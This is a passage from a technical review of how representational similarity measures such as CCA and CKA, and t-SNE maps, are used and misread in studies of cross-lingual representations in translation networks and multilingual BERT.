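Centring removes c and makes the two matrices identical, so CCA and CKA are 1 in both columns and would be 1 for any other offset.

With the smaller offset, each sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. At a perplexity of 30, the translation receives about 42% of the sentence's t-SNE affinity, and no other sentence receives more than 0.6%. t-SNE therefore tends to keep the pairs together, and the colours mix. With the larger offset, all 99 other English sentences are closer than the translation and fill the 90 places in the neighbour list, so no affinity links the languages and the map tends to show two separate clusters. The closest French sentence is still the translation, at a distance of 9 against 11 for the others, so sentence matching succeeds every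 time. Subtracting each language's mean before making the map puts every sentence exactly on its translation.

Neighbour mixing can mislead with parallel data like these. With the smaller offset, each sentence's nearest neighbour is its only translation, and the next 99 are all in its own language. Mixing is therefore 1 for k = 1 but only .07 for k = 15, which looks like near-total separation.

The scores of 1 in this example are also weaker evidence than they appear, because shuffling the French rows so that no sentence is paired with its translation leaves both CCA and CKA at 1. CCA always gives 1 with so few sentences in so many dimensions, and CKA doesn't change because all the sentences are equally similar, so the table of similarities is the same in any order. The two measures would still disagree with the map in a larger sample. With 10,000 varied sentences and 768 dimensions, both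 would remain at 1 after adding a constant offset of any size, but shuffling the rows would reduce the mean squared canonical correlation to about .08.

Shuffling also produces the opposite disagreement. Suppose there is no offset, and the French activations are the English ones assigned to the wrong translations. The map would show perfectly mixed colours, because t-SNE and UMAP never use the pairing. CCA and CKA, which do use it, would be at chance level with the 10,000 varied sentences. Colours can therefore mix even when the activations of sentences with the same meaning have nothing in common beyond belonging to the same overall cloud.

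A neighbour-based measure can also test alignment if it compares distances only within each language. For each English sentence, one can list its k nearest neighbours among the English activations and its translation's k nearest neighbours among the French ones, then count the meanings that appear on both lists. Like CKA, this overlap ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. The map and the correlation differ here because only the map keeps the offset between the languages, not because it uses neighbours.

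### High correlations from unrelated data

CCA sets its weights to maximise correlation, so it finds some correlation even in noise. With n sentences, each centred list of scores is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If X has at least n − 1 independent columns, weighted sums of them can produce every centred list of scores. If the same is true of Y, CCA can match any English list with an identical French one, and every canonical correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank set of activations with at least as many dimensions as inputs.

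The problem shrinks gradually as the number of sentences grows. For independent Gaussian data, the d columns of Q_Y span a random d-dimensional part of the (n − 1)-dimensional space. A unit vector from Q_X has, on average, a fraction d/(n − 1) of its squared length in that part, so the expected mean squared canonical correlation is

d / (n − 1)

The average over all ways of shuffling the pairs is the same for any data in which both matrices have d independent columns, whatever the distribution. This gives a chance level for real activations. With 768 dimensions, it falls slowly:

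| Sentences | CCA, all 768 directions | CCA after keeping 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .77 | .10 |
| 3,000 | .26 | .03 |
| 10,000 | .08 | .01 |

These values are averages of squared correlations. SVCCA uses the unsquared mean, which is higher. For 10,000 sentences and 768 directions of pure noise, the unsquared mean is about .24 and the first canonical correlation is about .53. A CCA score from a few thousand sentences is therefore uninterpretable without its chance level. One remedy is to fit the weights on half of the sentences and compute the correlations on the other half, where unrelated data should give values near zero.

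CKA doesn't fit any weights, but it is also biased upwards in small samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA approaches 1 even on random data as the number of features outgrows the number of samples. The bias comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain each sentence's similarity to itself. These entries are positive in both tables, so they match whether or not the languages do. Averaged over all shuffles of the pairs, linear CKA is

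√(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1), with r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here r is the effective dimension, which equals m if m directions share the variance equally and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With 1,000 sentences and an effective dimension of 20 in both languages, the chance level is .02, far below the .77 for CCA. In the example of 100 equally distant sentences, r is 99 and the chance level is 1, which is why shuffling had no effect.

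*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that CKA's chance level differs between layers because their effective dimensions differ. CKA could therefore rise from one layer to the next because the variance is spread differently, even if the languages correspond no better. The overlap of neighbour lists avoids this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at every layer.

The standard correction removes the diagonals. Let K and L be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on the diagonal, and let S(·) be the sum of all entries of a table. The corrected numerator is

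HSIC(K, L) = [S(K∘L) + S(K)S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where K∘L multiplies matching entries and KL is the ordinary matrix product. Debiased CKA divides this by √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)). *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same estimator to average HSIC over small batches, so that the result doesn't depend on the batch size and the whole data set need not fit in memory. For unrelated data, the corrected numerator averages zero. In the example of 100 sentences, debiased CKA is 0/0, which is a more sensible result than 1, because those similarities contain no information about which sentence is which.

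An alternative is to shuffle the pairs many times and subtract a high quantile of the resulting scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applied this calibration to the claim that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger, and found that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA. A researcher who compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match has to take the best match in every shuffle too. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the pair of layers with the highest chance level then sets the threshold, even if the real match is between other layers. On this account, this procedure may be why the trend towards greater similarity in CKA vanished after calibration. Debiased CKA is less affected by this problem, since its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

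Removing the bias doesn't remove the sampling error. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on samples of different sizes and found that linear CKA became stable with about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. The numbers may differ for sentences, but these results suggest that conclusions about fine detail need larger samples than conclusions about the overall arrangement. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives error bounds that don't depend on the number of dimensions.

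### Results that depend on a few points or directions

A few high-variance directions can determine a CKA score, because each direction's influence grows with the square of its variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves this by changing one principal component at a time. It also shows that normalised Bures similarity, a closely related measure, depends on the variance only linearly.

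Suppose a direction that encodes sentence length accounts for half of the variance in each language, and 100 other directions share the rest equally. If English and French agree on length and on nothing else, CKA with a large sample is

.5² / (.5² + 100 × .005²) = .99

The mean squared canonical correlation is only 1/101, or about .01. A researcher who saw only the CKA score would conclude that the languages are almost perfectly aligned, although the model might represent their meanings quite differently. Neither score identifies the shared direction. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes this as the main limitation of most such measures, which quantify how similar two sets of activations are without showing what makes them similar.

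CKA can also be far too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong, irrelevant noise in many dimensions to one of two otherwise identical sets of activations. CKA then can't exceed roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal and n is the number of inputs. With 20 signal dimensions and 2,000 inputs, this limit is about .10. The entire signal is still present, though, and a linear map could recover it if the noise lies in separate directions.

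A single sentence can have a similar effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) examine such weaknesses in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, and Klabunde and colleagues' survey includes the extreme case, in which moving one point far enough brings CKA close to zero. For example, 1,000 sentences might have identical activations in both languages, with an effective dimension of 20. If one French sentence is then moved along a direction in which the others don't vary, the formula gives a CKA of .71, down from 1, when that sentence is 15 times as far from the mean as a typical one, and .10 at 47 times, even though the other 999 sentences still match perfectly. CCA stays at 1 because it can ignore the new direction.

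Davari and colleagues also found that they could change CKA a lot without substantially changing what the network does. This is a serious objection to using a low CKA score as evidence that a network processes two languages separately, but a weaker one to using CKA to describe the activations, since the moved sentence does account for most of their variance. Recomputing a score without the most extreme sentences, or without the largest principal components, takes little work and would expose both problems.

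CKA can also miss small differences. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how instructions change a model's activations, proves that for small perturbations the drop in CKA grows with the square of the perturbation's size. Halving the perturbation cuts the drop to about a quarter, so a score near 1 does not rule out small differences that later layers may amplify.

All four measures also capture only linear relationships. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as poorly suited to activations that lie on a strongly curved surface and uses a rank-based measure instead. If the French activations were a bent version of the English ones, a linear measure could show a weak match even though every sentence had an exact counterpart.

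### Which measure to trust

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starts, then checked how often each measure matched a layer to the corresponding layer in another network. Linear CKA matched layers correctly in 99.3% of cases, PWCCA in 11.1% and SVCCA in at most 15.1%. Many researchers have since preferred CKA.

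The same paper contains a less familiar result that matters more for language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation models, using activations from 3,000 sentences, all of the measures did reasonably well and linear CKA lost its lead. The accuracy depended on where in each sublayer they took the activations:

| Measure | After layer normalisation | After the residual connection |
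|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared) | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 73.6% |

The evidence that CKA is generally superior comes from image networks and does not extend to the kind of network that multilingual studies use. A version of CKA with a bell-shaped similarity function did better, at 92.3% and 98.1%, but only with a suitable width. With a narrower function, both figures fell to about 76%.

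No single measure does best across newer benchmarks either. ReSi covers 14 network designs, each trained from ten random starts, on seven data sets of images, text and graphs. One of its tests checks whether a measure ranks the 45 pairs of networks with the same design in the same order as the differences in their accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests a new measure against 24 existing ones on ReSi, describes their performance as very task-dependent. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead evaluates measures by how well they distinguish families of models. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity of activations generally can't be expected to track similarity of outputs, so a measure that fails a test like ReSi's may still describe the activations correctly.

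These benchmarks compare separate networks, so a measure that does well on them may not be right for comparing two languages in one network. For that comparison, the choice of measure should depend on the claim being tested. CCA on held-out sentences is a reasonable test of whether any linear correspondence exists, provided that low-variance directions should count as much as high-variance ones. Debiased CKA is better for testing whether the broad arrangement is the same, and neuron-wise correlation is better for testing whether the same coordinates behave alike.

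Even a suitable measure needs reference points for interpreting its values. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so .7 could be high for one pair of languages and layers and low for another. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, Wu (2022) compares the CKA of parallel sentences with two baselines. The first uses English paraphrases, which he made by translating English sentences into French and back. For the second, he passed the non-English sentences through an encoder with random weights. If French translations score nearly as high as English paraphrases, then by this measure translation changes the representations little more than rewording does. If they score no higher than with the random encoder, training has contributed no similarity that CKA can detect.

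## What did maps and correlations show about translation networks?

A surprising result in machine translation led researchers to ask whether a neural network has an interlingua. Johnson and colleagues trained one network on several language pairs by adding a token that names the target language to the start of each source sentence. The network was otherwise an ordinary translation system of its time. An encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token, and a decoder writes the translation piece by piece. At each step, an attention mechanism gives every encoder vector a weight, and the weighted sum, called the context vector, carries information about the source sentence to the decoder.

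The network could also translate between languages never paired in its training data, which is called zero-shot translation. The usual measure of quality is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference. A network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.6 from Portuguese to Spanish. Adding the two reverse directions raised this to 24.8, even though neither has Portuguese as its source or Spanish as its target. Translating through English with ordinary networks scored 30.9.

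Zero-shot translation is itself evidence of some shared use of encodings across languages. The network learned to write Spanish only from English encodings, yet it can also write Spanish from Portuguese ones. The lower scores suggest that the sharing was incomplete, especially for unrelated languages. A larger network scored 9.1 when it translated Spanish directly into Japanese and 18.0 when it translated through English.

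### The map behind the interlingua claim

For their main map, Johnson and colleagues used a network trained to translate English to and from Japanese and Korean. They collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean, and translated every sentence into the other two languages. This gave 444 translations and 9,978 context vectors, one per decoding step. They used t-SNE to place the vectors in three dimensions. The paper prints a flat view of this three-dimensional map, so the visible gaps also depend on the viewing angle. Lines join the steps of each translation, and everything from one triple has the same colour.

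The map shows well-defined clusters, each of a single colour. In a close-up of one cluster, for a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, colour instead marks the source language, and all three languages appear. Johnson and colleagues took this as strong visual evidence of a shared representation.

Some of the clustering would occur in almost any network. All the context vectors of one translation are weighted sums of the same encoder vectors, so they tend to lie together. The six translations in a triple also start from only three source sentences. The overlap between the three source languages is more informative, because the map could have split each triple by source language. With 74 triples, chance cannot explain why the three versions of a sentence generally end up together.

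But the test was easy. For translations of a sentence to overlap on this map, they only need to differ less from one another than the 74 sentences do, and the collection didn't deliberately include nearly identical sentences, such as two that differ in one number. The stratosphere sentence also contains "10km" and "50km", which can look the same in all three languages. Johnson and colleagues note that numbers, dates and names often use a common script in Japanese and Korean text. Some of the closeness may therefore come from shared tokens rather than shared meaning.

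Johnson and colleagues also gave no baseline for the map, such as the same picture for an untrained network, and did not count neighbours in the original 1,024 dimensions. They could have checked how often a context vector's nearest neighbour from another source language belonged to the same triple, which would happen by chance about once in 74 tries. They do not report the map's perplexity setting or any repeated runs, and they show the source languages for only one cluster. They acknowledge that some of their other networks gave less clean pictures.

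Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023), in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, add that the clusters form around sentences, not words. If the network used a common code for words, one would expect the context vectors for French "voiture" and German "Auto" to be similar when it writes "car". A map that groups whole sentences does not show whether they are.

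### The zero-shot region

The second map came from the network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. It shows 459 translations of 153 triples, and a third of the translations are zero-shot, from Portuguese to Spanish. Many of the zero-shot translations formed a large separate region, while others lay among the vectors from the trained directions. The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims that there is a form of interlingua between all the languages involved.

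Johnson and colleagues noticed that translations in the separate region tended to have lower BLEU scores, so they measured distances in the 1,024-dimensional space. They treated each translation as a path through its context vectors and compared a zero-shot translation's path with that of the same sentence in a trained direction. If one path had five steps and the other nine, they interpolated four evenly spaced points on the shorter path so that both had nine. The average distance between matching points correlated with BLEU at −.42. Zero-shot translations that stayed close to the trained path were usually better, but distance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in quality.

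This correlation doesn't use the map's coordinates, so distortion by t-SNE cannot have produced it. The map was useful here because it suggested something to measure. The cause of the correlation is less clear. Attention depends partly on what the decoder has already generated, so a translation that goes wrong early can produce unusual context vectors later. Long or difficult sentences might also lower BLEU and increase the distance.

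### Separate clusters with a common decoder

Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, tried to build an interlingua. They gave each language its own encoder and decoder, with no shared parameters, and trained them so that any encoder could work with any decoder. When they penalised the distance between two languages' encodings, all sentences collapsed into the same region and the decoder could no longer tell them apart. Overlap between languages is therefore informative only if sentences with different meanings stay separate.

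They replaced the distance penalty with

loss = 1 − correlation between the encodings of parallel sentences

The correlation subtracts each language's mean and divides by its spread, so it is unaffected by differences between languages in offset or scale. The researchers trained a network on Turkish and English, then froze its English decoder and trained a new Kazakh encoder to work with it.

A UMAP map of 381 parallel sentences in English, Turkish and Kazakh showed a separate cluster for each language. Yet the same English decoder could translate from both Turkish and Kazakh. It scored 14.8 BLEU from Turkish and 4.4 from Kazakh, slightly better than ordinary networks at 14.3 and 3.8. The Kazakh encoder also worked with the Turkish decoder, although the two had never been trained together. They scored 4.4, compared with 4.7 for ordinary networks that translated through English. The Kazakh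 scores are very low, but the Turkish result still shows that separate clusters don't rule out a common decoder.

Escolano and colleagues suggest that the clusters may be separate because the loss doesn't constrain where each language lies. This would be a practical case of the offset example in the previous section. They could have checked this explanation by subtracting each language's mean and redrawing the map.

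Escolano and colleagues also tested directly how interchangeable the encodings were. The English decoder reproduced the original sentences almost exactly from English encodings, with a BLEU score of 90.5, but scored 14.8 from Turkish encodings. The Turkish decoder scored 96.2 from Turkish encodings and 12.6 from English ones. They conclude that the system was still far from having a common representation.

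The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the encodings. Copying a sentence is much easier than translating it, and a good translation can use different words from the reference. An ordinary Turkish-to-English network scored only 14.3 on the same task, which suggests that much of the shortfall may come from the small training set of about 200,000 sentence pairs. The test shows that the encodings were not interchangeable, but not how much they differed.

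### Correlations across 103 languages

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) did not compare individual points but used SVCCA, the version of canonical correlation that first discards low-variance directions. Their network translated 102 languages to and from English and was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs. They passed nearly 3,000 parallel sentences through it in every language, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and computed an SVCCA score for every pair of languages at each layer.

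When the target was English, the representations of the source languages became more similar from the bottom of the encoder to the top, but even at the top they were "far from perfectly aligned". In the decoder, the activations for the English output diverged again depending on the source language.

Translation from English is harder to reconcile with the idea of an interlingua. The encodings of the same English sentences differed depending on the target language, and the differences grew in higher layers of the encoder. Some difference is unavoidable because the input starts with a target-language token, but SVCCA ignores constant offsets, so the token must have done more than shift every sentence's encoding by the same amount. A language-neutral encoding of meaning would not depend on the target language in this way.

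The pooling method affects how far this divergence goes. In a second analysis, Kudugunta and colleagues treated each token as a separate data point instead of averaging over the sentence. The scores showed a similar trend except at the top of the encoder, where the divergence disappeared. The researchers suspect this disappearance was an artefact of the token-level method.

The rise in similarity between source languages also needs to be compared with a chance level, which the paper doesn't report. With 3,000 sentences, unrelated activations would have a mean squared canonical correlation of .07 if SVCCA kept 200 directions and .20 if it kept 600. Similarity could therefore appear to rise between layers because the variance is spread over more directions.

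The other main result was that languages grouped by family, which is hard to explain by chance. Slavic, Germanic, Romance and other families formed clusters, and the Slavic languages divided further into their recognised branches. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman script.

The pictures of these clusters are themselves nonlinear embeddings. Kudugunta and colleagues used Laplacian eigenmaps, which turn a table of similarities into coordinates by minimising

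Σ sᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

where sᵢⱼ is the SVCCA score of two languages and yᵢ and yⱼ are their positions. A constraint on the overall spread stops all the points from landing on the same spot. Each point stands for a whole language, not a sentence. The method places languages with high scores close together, but distances on the plot don't reproduce the scores.

In one plot, a few languages with little training data appeared where the Romance, Germanic and Indo-Aryan clusters met. Kudugunta and colleagues called this intersection an artefact of the visualisation but accepted the family clusters as real. The clusters' agreement with established language families is a good reason to trust them, but a reader cannot tell from the plot alone which features are real.

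The lists of nearest neighbours by SVCCA score are better evidence, because they don't depend on the two-dimensional layout. In the input embeddings, before the first encoder layer, the five closest languages to Yiddish were Lao, German, Thai, Hmong and Korean. At the top of the encoder they were German, Norwegian, Danish, Portuguese and Macedonian. Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew script, so a shared alphabet can't explain the second list. Similar training text might explain part of the pattern for some languages. Sinhala, an Indo-Aryan language, moved close to Tamil, which may reflect a long history of contact in Sri Lanka or web pages about the same local politics.

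### Why the two results are compatible

Johnson and colleagues' map and Kudugunta and colleagues' correlations were based on different data. The map showed context vectors at single decoding steps in a recurrent network for three languages. The correlations used whole-sentence averages from each layer of a Transformer, a later design, for 103 languages. The contrast between the two results therefore can't show that the t-SNE map was misleading or that SVCCA is the more accurate method.

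Both findings could be true of the same network. Translations can lie closer together than unrelated sentences do, which produces clusters by meaning, while the match between languages remains imperfect and varies by language family.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* shows how strongly the choice of inputs can affect the results. It examines the encoder of a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation network, using 101 basic words in 135 languages. When each word is the whole input, concepts account for 44.7% of the variance, language offsets for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. When the same words appear inside an English sentence, "I saw a {word} near the river", language offsets account for 3.8%.

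The study measures separation by concept as

average distance between concepts / average distance between languages for the same concept

For words on their own, the ratio is 1.15, barely above the 1.01 from shuffled concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean raises it to 2.46. Subtracting only the overall mean, which distorts cosine distances, raises it to 1.76, so that step accounts for about half of the gain. When the words are in the English sentence, the ratio is 2.25 before any correction. A neighbour embedding could therefore plausibly group isolated words by language and the same words in context by concept. However, the English sentence gives every word the same surroundings, which helps bring the languages together.

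The study also supports the finding that languages converge in the higher layers of the encoder. In a test with 39 languages and the English frame, the distance between languages for the same concept fell from .240 to .136 between the seventh and eleventh of the twelve layers, while the distance between concepts hardly changed, from .466 to .462. If the shared frame alone had caused this fall, it would probably have drawn different concepts together too, so the two distances are better evidence of convergence than a rise in similarity alone would be.

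Its evidence on language families is more mixed. Within branches of a family, distances between languages in the encoder correlate at .65 with differences in how their basic words sound. Across all 88 languages with pronunciation data, the correlation is only .13 with the English frame and .24 without it. These correlations are low partly because nearly all pairs of unrelated languages reach the maximum difference in sound, which leaves little variation.

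### Does similarity help translation?

Kudugunta and colleagues made an early connection between activations and translation quality by fine-tuning their network on one language pair at a time. Languages whose encodings changed most during fine-tuning, as measured by SVCCA, also tended to lose the most BLEU. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The result is about how much a language's encodings change under further training, so it doesn't show that similarity between languages improves translation.

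Stap and colleagues addressed that question with a network trained on TED talk transcripts to translate 58 languages to and from English. They gave it the same sentence in two source languages and measured the cosine similarity between the two context vectors at each step of the same English target. Using one target avoids the problem in the earlier correlation, where a bad translation could itself change the context vectors. The similarity was .86 for French and Portuguese. It was .58 even for Bengali and Spanish, which are quite different, so the values need a baseline.

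They combined similarity with differences in translation quality to predict how much a language ℓ gains from multilingual training:

transfer potential of ℓ = Σ [Δ(ℓ, ℓ′) / max |Δ|] × similarity(ℓ, ℓ′)

The sum runs over the other source languages. Δ is positive if ℓ′ scores higher than ℓ when each has its own network, so a language has high potential if it resembles languages that translate well. Bosnian had a potential of .28 and gained 20.1 BLEU from multilingual training, while Hebrew had a potential of −.39 and lost 3.7. Across languages, potential and gain had a rank correlation of .77.

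Most of this predictive power comes from the differences in BLEU, not from similarity. In Stap (2025), *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a thesis that includes the same study, the correlation with gains is .56 for the BLEU differences alone and .28 for similarity alone. (The text of the 2023 paper gives .77 for similarity alone, but its table matches the thesis.) Languages whose separate networks translate poorly have more room to improve, whatever their activations look like. Similarity adds some information, since the combined score predicts gains better than the BLEU differences alone, but the combined score still leaves a lot unexplained. Galician and Finnish had nearly equal potentials, .23 and .21, yet Galician gained 16.8 BLEU and Finnish only 3.8.

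Stap and colleagues also trained small networks with either the five most similar or the five least similar languages, using equal amounts of data. Belarusian scored 16.2 BLEU with the first group and 9.4 with the second, and Bengali scored 12.9 and 6.2. For Belarusian, though, the most similar languages were Ukrainian, Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian. All are Slavic and are normally written in Cyrillic, so a linguist might have chosen the same five without looking at any activations.

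The similarities also depend on the training data. Stap and colleagues predicted them from properties of the languages and their texts, and the most important predictor was how often two languages had training sentences with the same English translation. Languages may appear merged partly because their training sentences came from translations of the same talks.

The strongest evidence that similarity helps comes from changing it. Stap and colleagues added a loss that rewards similar context vectors when two source languages lead to the same English text. As a control, they trained a network on the same batches of data without this loss. The table gives the average BLEU into English on a separate set of Wikipedia sentences:

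| Training sentences per language | Original network | Same batches, no similarity loss | With similarity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 to 150,000 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| Over 150,000 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 17.4 |

The control network did not differ significantly from the original, so the gains come from the loss, not the new batches. Translation improved significantly for all 12 languages with the least data but became significantly worse for 13 of the 17 with the most. Greater similarity can therefore improve translation for languages with little data, but it slightly harms translation for languages with plenty. As Stap and colleagues point out, nearly identical context vectors lead to the same translation, but different ones can too, so a network can translate well without fully merging its representations of the source languages.

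## Why did studies of multilingual BERT reach opposite conclusions?

Multilingual BERT was trained on text in about a hundred languages, with no indication of which sentences were translations of each other. Yet when researchers fine-tune it on a task in English alone, it can often do the same task in other languages, an ability called zero-shot transfer.

This ability suggests that the network represents different languages similarly somewhere in its 12 layers. But one team found that the representations become less similar with depth, while another found that they become more similar until about the fifth layer. Both teams used measures that ignore constant offsets between languages, so an offset can't explain the disagreement.

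### Divergence and convergence

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, took 15,000 examples from XNLI, a data set for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. They fed each pair of sentences to multilingual BERT in several languages and compared the [CLS] token's vectors using PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation that weights directions by importance. Similarity between languages fell steadily with depth, then jumped in the last layer. Fine-tuning on XNLI did not change the downward trend. They concluded that the network divides its representations by language and has no interlingua.

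They attribute the final jump to a three-class classification layer, but the network had no such layer before fine-tuning. A similar explanation might still work, because pretraining used the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second sentence followed the first.

Singh and colleagues also saw a sign of partition in how the languages grouped into families. They clustered 28 languages by PWCCA score, and from layer 6 onwards the resulting tree closely resembled the ones linguists draw. For example, Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek formed one group, although they use several scripts. But a clustering program produces a tree from any table of similarities, even one in which every value lies between .90 and .95, so the tree shows which languages are relatively close but not whether any are far apart.

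Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, averaged the token vectors within each of 1,000 parallel sentences and compared languages with CKA. After fine-tuning, similarity between English and Russian rose to .78 at layer 5 and then declined. The curve had the same shape before fine-tuning and for other languages. They argue that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers carry out the task.

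They supported this with an experiment that doesn't depend on any similarity measure. They replaced the weights of two adjacent layers with random values, fine-tuned the network on English, and tested it on English and on other languages. For parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the scores out of 100 changed as follows:

| Layers reset | English | Other languages (average) |
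|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 88.98 | 53.23 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

The lowest layers hardly matter for English but matter a great deal for transfer. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the difference, because in a separate test, resetting these layers lowered scores by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 points on French translations of the English test sentences. This is strong evidence that the lower layers are important for transfer, but it doesn't show that similarity peaks at layer 5.

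Muller and colleagues also report that CKA correlates with the gap between English and transfer performance (.76 for parsing and .47 for recognising names). They define the gap as same-language minus cross-language performance, so a positive correlation would mean that languages with more similar representations transfer worse. They presumably subtracted in the other order. They noted that their results conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who had studied a more demanding task, but did not resolve the conflict.

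Later papers usually cite a third study, *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019), in support of convergence, but it found that similarity was highest in the first few layers and lower in the last ones. Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained their own eight-layer models, some on two languages and some on one, and compared averaged vectors using CKA, as Muller and colleagues did later. Smaller networks trained on fewer languages may not behave like multilingual BERT, but the result shows that comparing averaged vectors with CKA doesn't always produce a peak in the middle layers.

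They also fitted rotations between models trained separately on single languages. The rotations worked best at higher layers for translating individual words, at middle layers for transferring parsing and name recognition, and at lower layers for finding the translation of a sentence. The layer at which languages are most alike therefore depends on whether a researcher compares words or sentences. For sentences, CKA correlated above .9 with the accuracy of finding translations after rotation in all four language pairs, which supports using CKA to measure alignment, at least in these models.

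### Two choices that had to coincide

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both trends on similar data. They paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, using 10,000 parallel sentences per pair. They then crossed the two ways of pooling with three measures:

| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
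| [CLS] token | diverges | converges | converges |
| Average of tokens | converges weakly | converges | converges |

Languages grew apart only when they combined [CLS] with PWCCA. Changing either the pooling or the measure was enough to remove the effect.

The [CLS] vector is a poor summary of a sentence in the early layers. It starts out identical for every input, because it represents the same token in the same position, and only gradually takes in information from the other tokens. In the first five layers, the average cosine between [CLS] vectors was close to 1 for both translations and unrelated sentences. When Del and Fishel also tested sentence matching among 10,000 candidates, accuracy with [CLS] was almost zero in layers 0 to 4. It improved later but remained about 30 percentage points below the accuracy with averaged vectors.

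PWCCA can be high even when matching fails, because the vectors of sentences and their translations can correlate for reasons other than meaning. Suppose an early [CLS] vector varies only with sentence length, and the 10,000 sentences have 50 different lengths. Long sentences usually have long translations, so the correlation is high. But about 200 candidates share each length, so matching succeeds only about once in 200 times. If deeper layers add meaning to the vector, and meaning correlates less closely than length between the two languages, PWCCA will fall while matching improves.

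Del and Fishel did not test this explanation, but they found that matching improved over the same layers in which PWCCA fell, so the fall is not good evidence that sentences with the same meaning become harder to relate. SVCCA and CKA, which give most weight to high-variance directions, rose on the same [CLS] vectors. This suggests that the high-variance directions became more alike while many lower-variance ones became less so.

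Del and Fishel (2022) summarise the cause less exactly. They attribute the conflict to pooling in one passage and say in another that changing the measure alone resolves it. Either change does remove the divergence, but Singh and colleagues' result depended on both the pooling and the measure.

The evidence favours convergence in multilingual BERT, mainly because of the reset experiment and sentence matching. Del and Fishel recommend averaging with SVCCA or CKA partly because the results agree with studies of the network's behaviour, so the similarity curves can't separately confirm that behaviour.

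### A map and a correlation on the same question

Del and Fishel's first paper also compares a map with a linear measure, which is rare. They used t-SNE on sentences in English, German, French, Swahili and Urdu at successive layers. In layers 0 to 2, all five languages were separate. In layers 5 to 8, English, German and French mixed, while Swahili and Urdu stayed apart. In the last layers, the three European languages separated again. Del and Fishel don't give the model or the perplexity in the text.

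They also computed CKA for all 378 pairs of 28 languages at every layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-R. Most pairs had high similarity in the middle layers, but a few scored far lower. These mainly involved Urdu and Hindi, and possibly Swahili and Thai.

The map and CKA agree that most of the languages come together in the middle layers and that Urdu remains apart. This agreement is informative because the two methods miss different things. t-SNE ignores which sentences are translations of each other, and CKA ignores offsets. The map alone would have left several questions undecided:

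- English, German and French would also mix if each sentence lay far from its translations. The high CKA scores show that the pairing matters, as does successful sentence matching for French.
- Urdu could form its own cluster because of a constant offset alone. Its low CKA scores point to a different arrangement of sentences as well.
- The European languages could separate in the outer layers because an offset grows or because their arrangements diverge. CKA falls towards the end, so the arrangements change to some extent, but an offset may still account for most of the visible gap.

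Swahili is a less certain case because it is clearly separate on the map but only a possible outlier in CKA. An offset could produce that difference, but Del and Fishel did not redraw the map with the language means removed.

The choice of languages also affects the conclusion. Swahili and Urdu both have little training text, so a reader of the map might conclude that scarce data keeps languages apart. The CKA results also include Hindi, a close relative of Urdu, which suggests that relatedness may matter too, though Del and Fishel leave the cause open.

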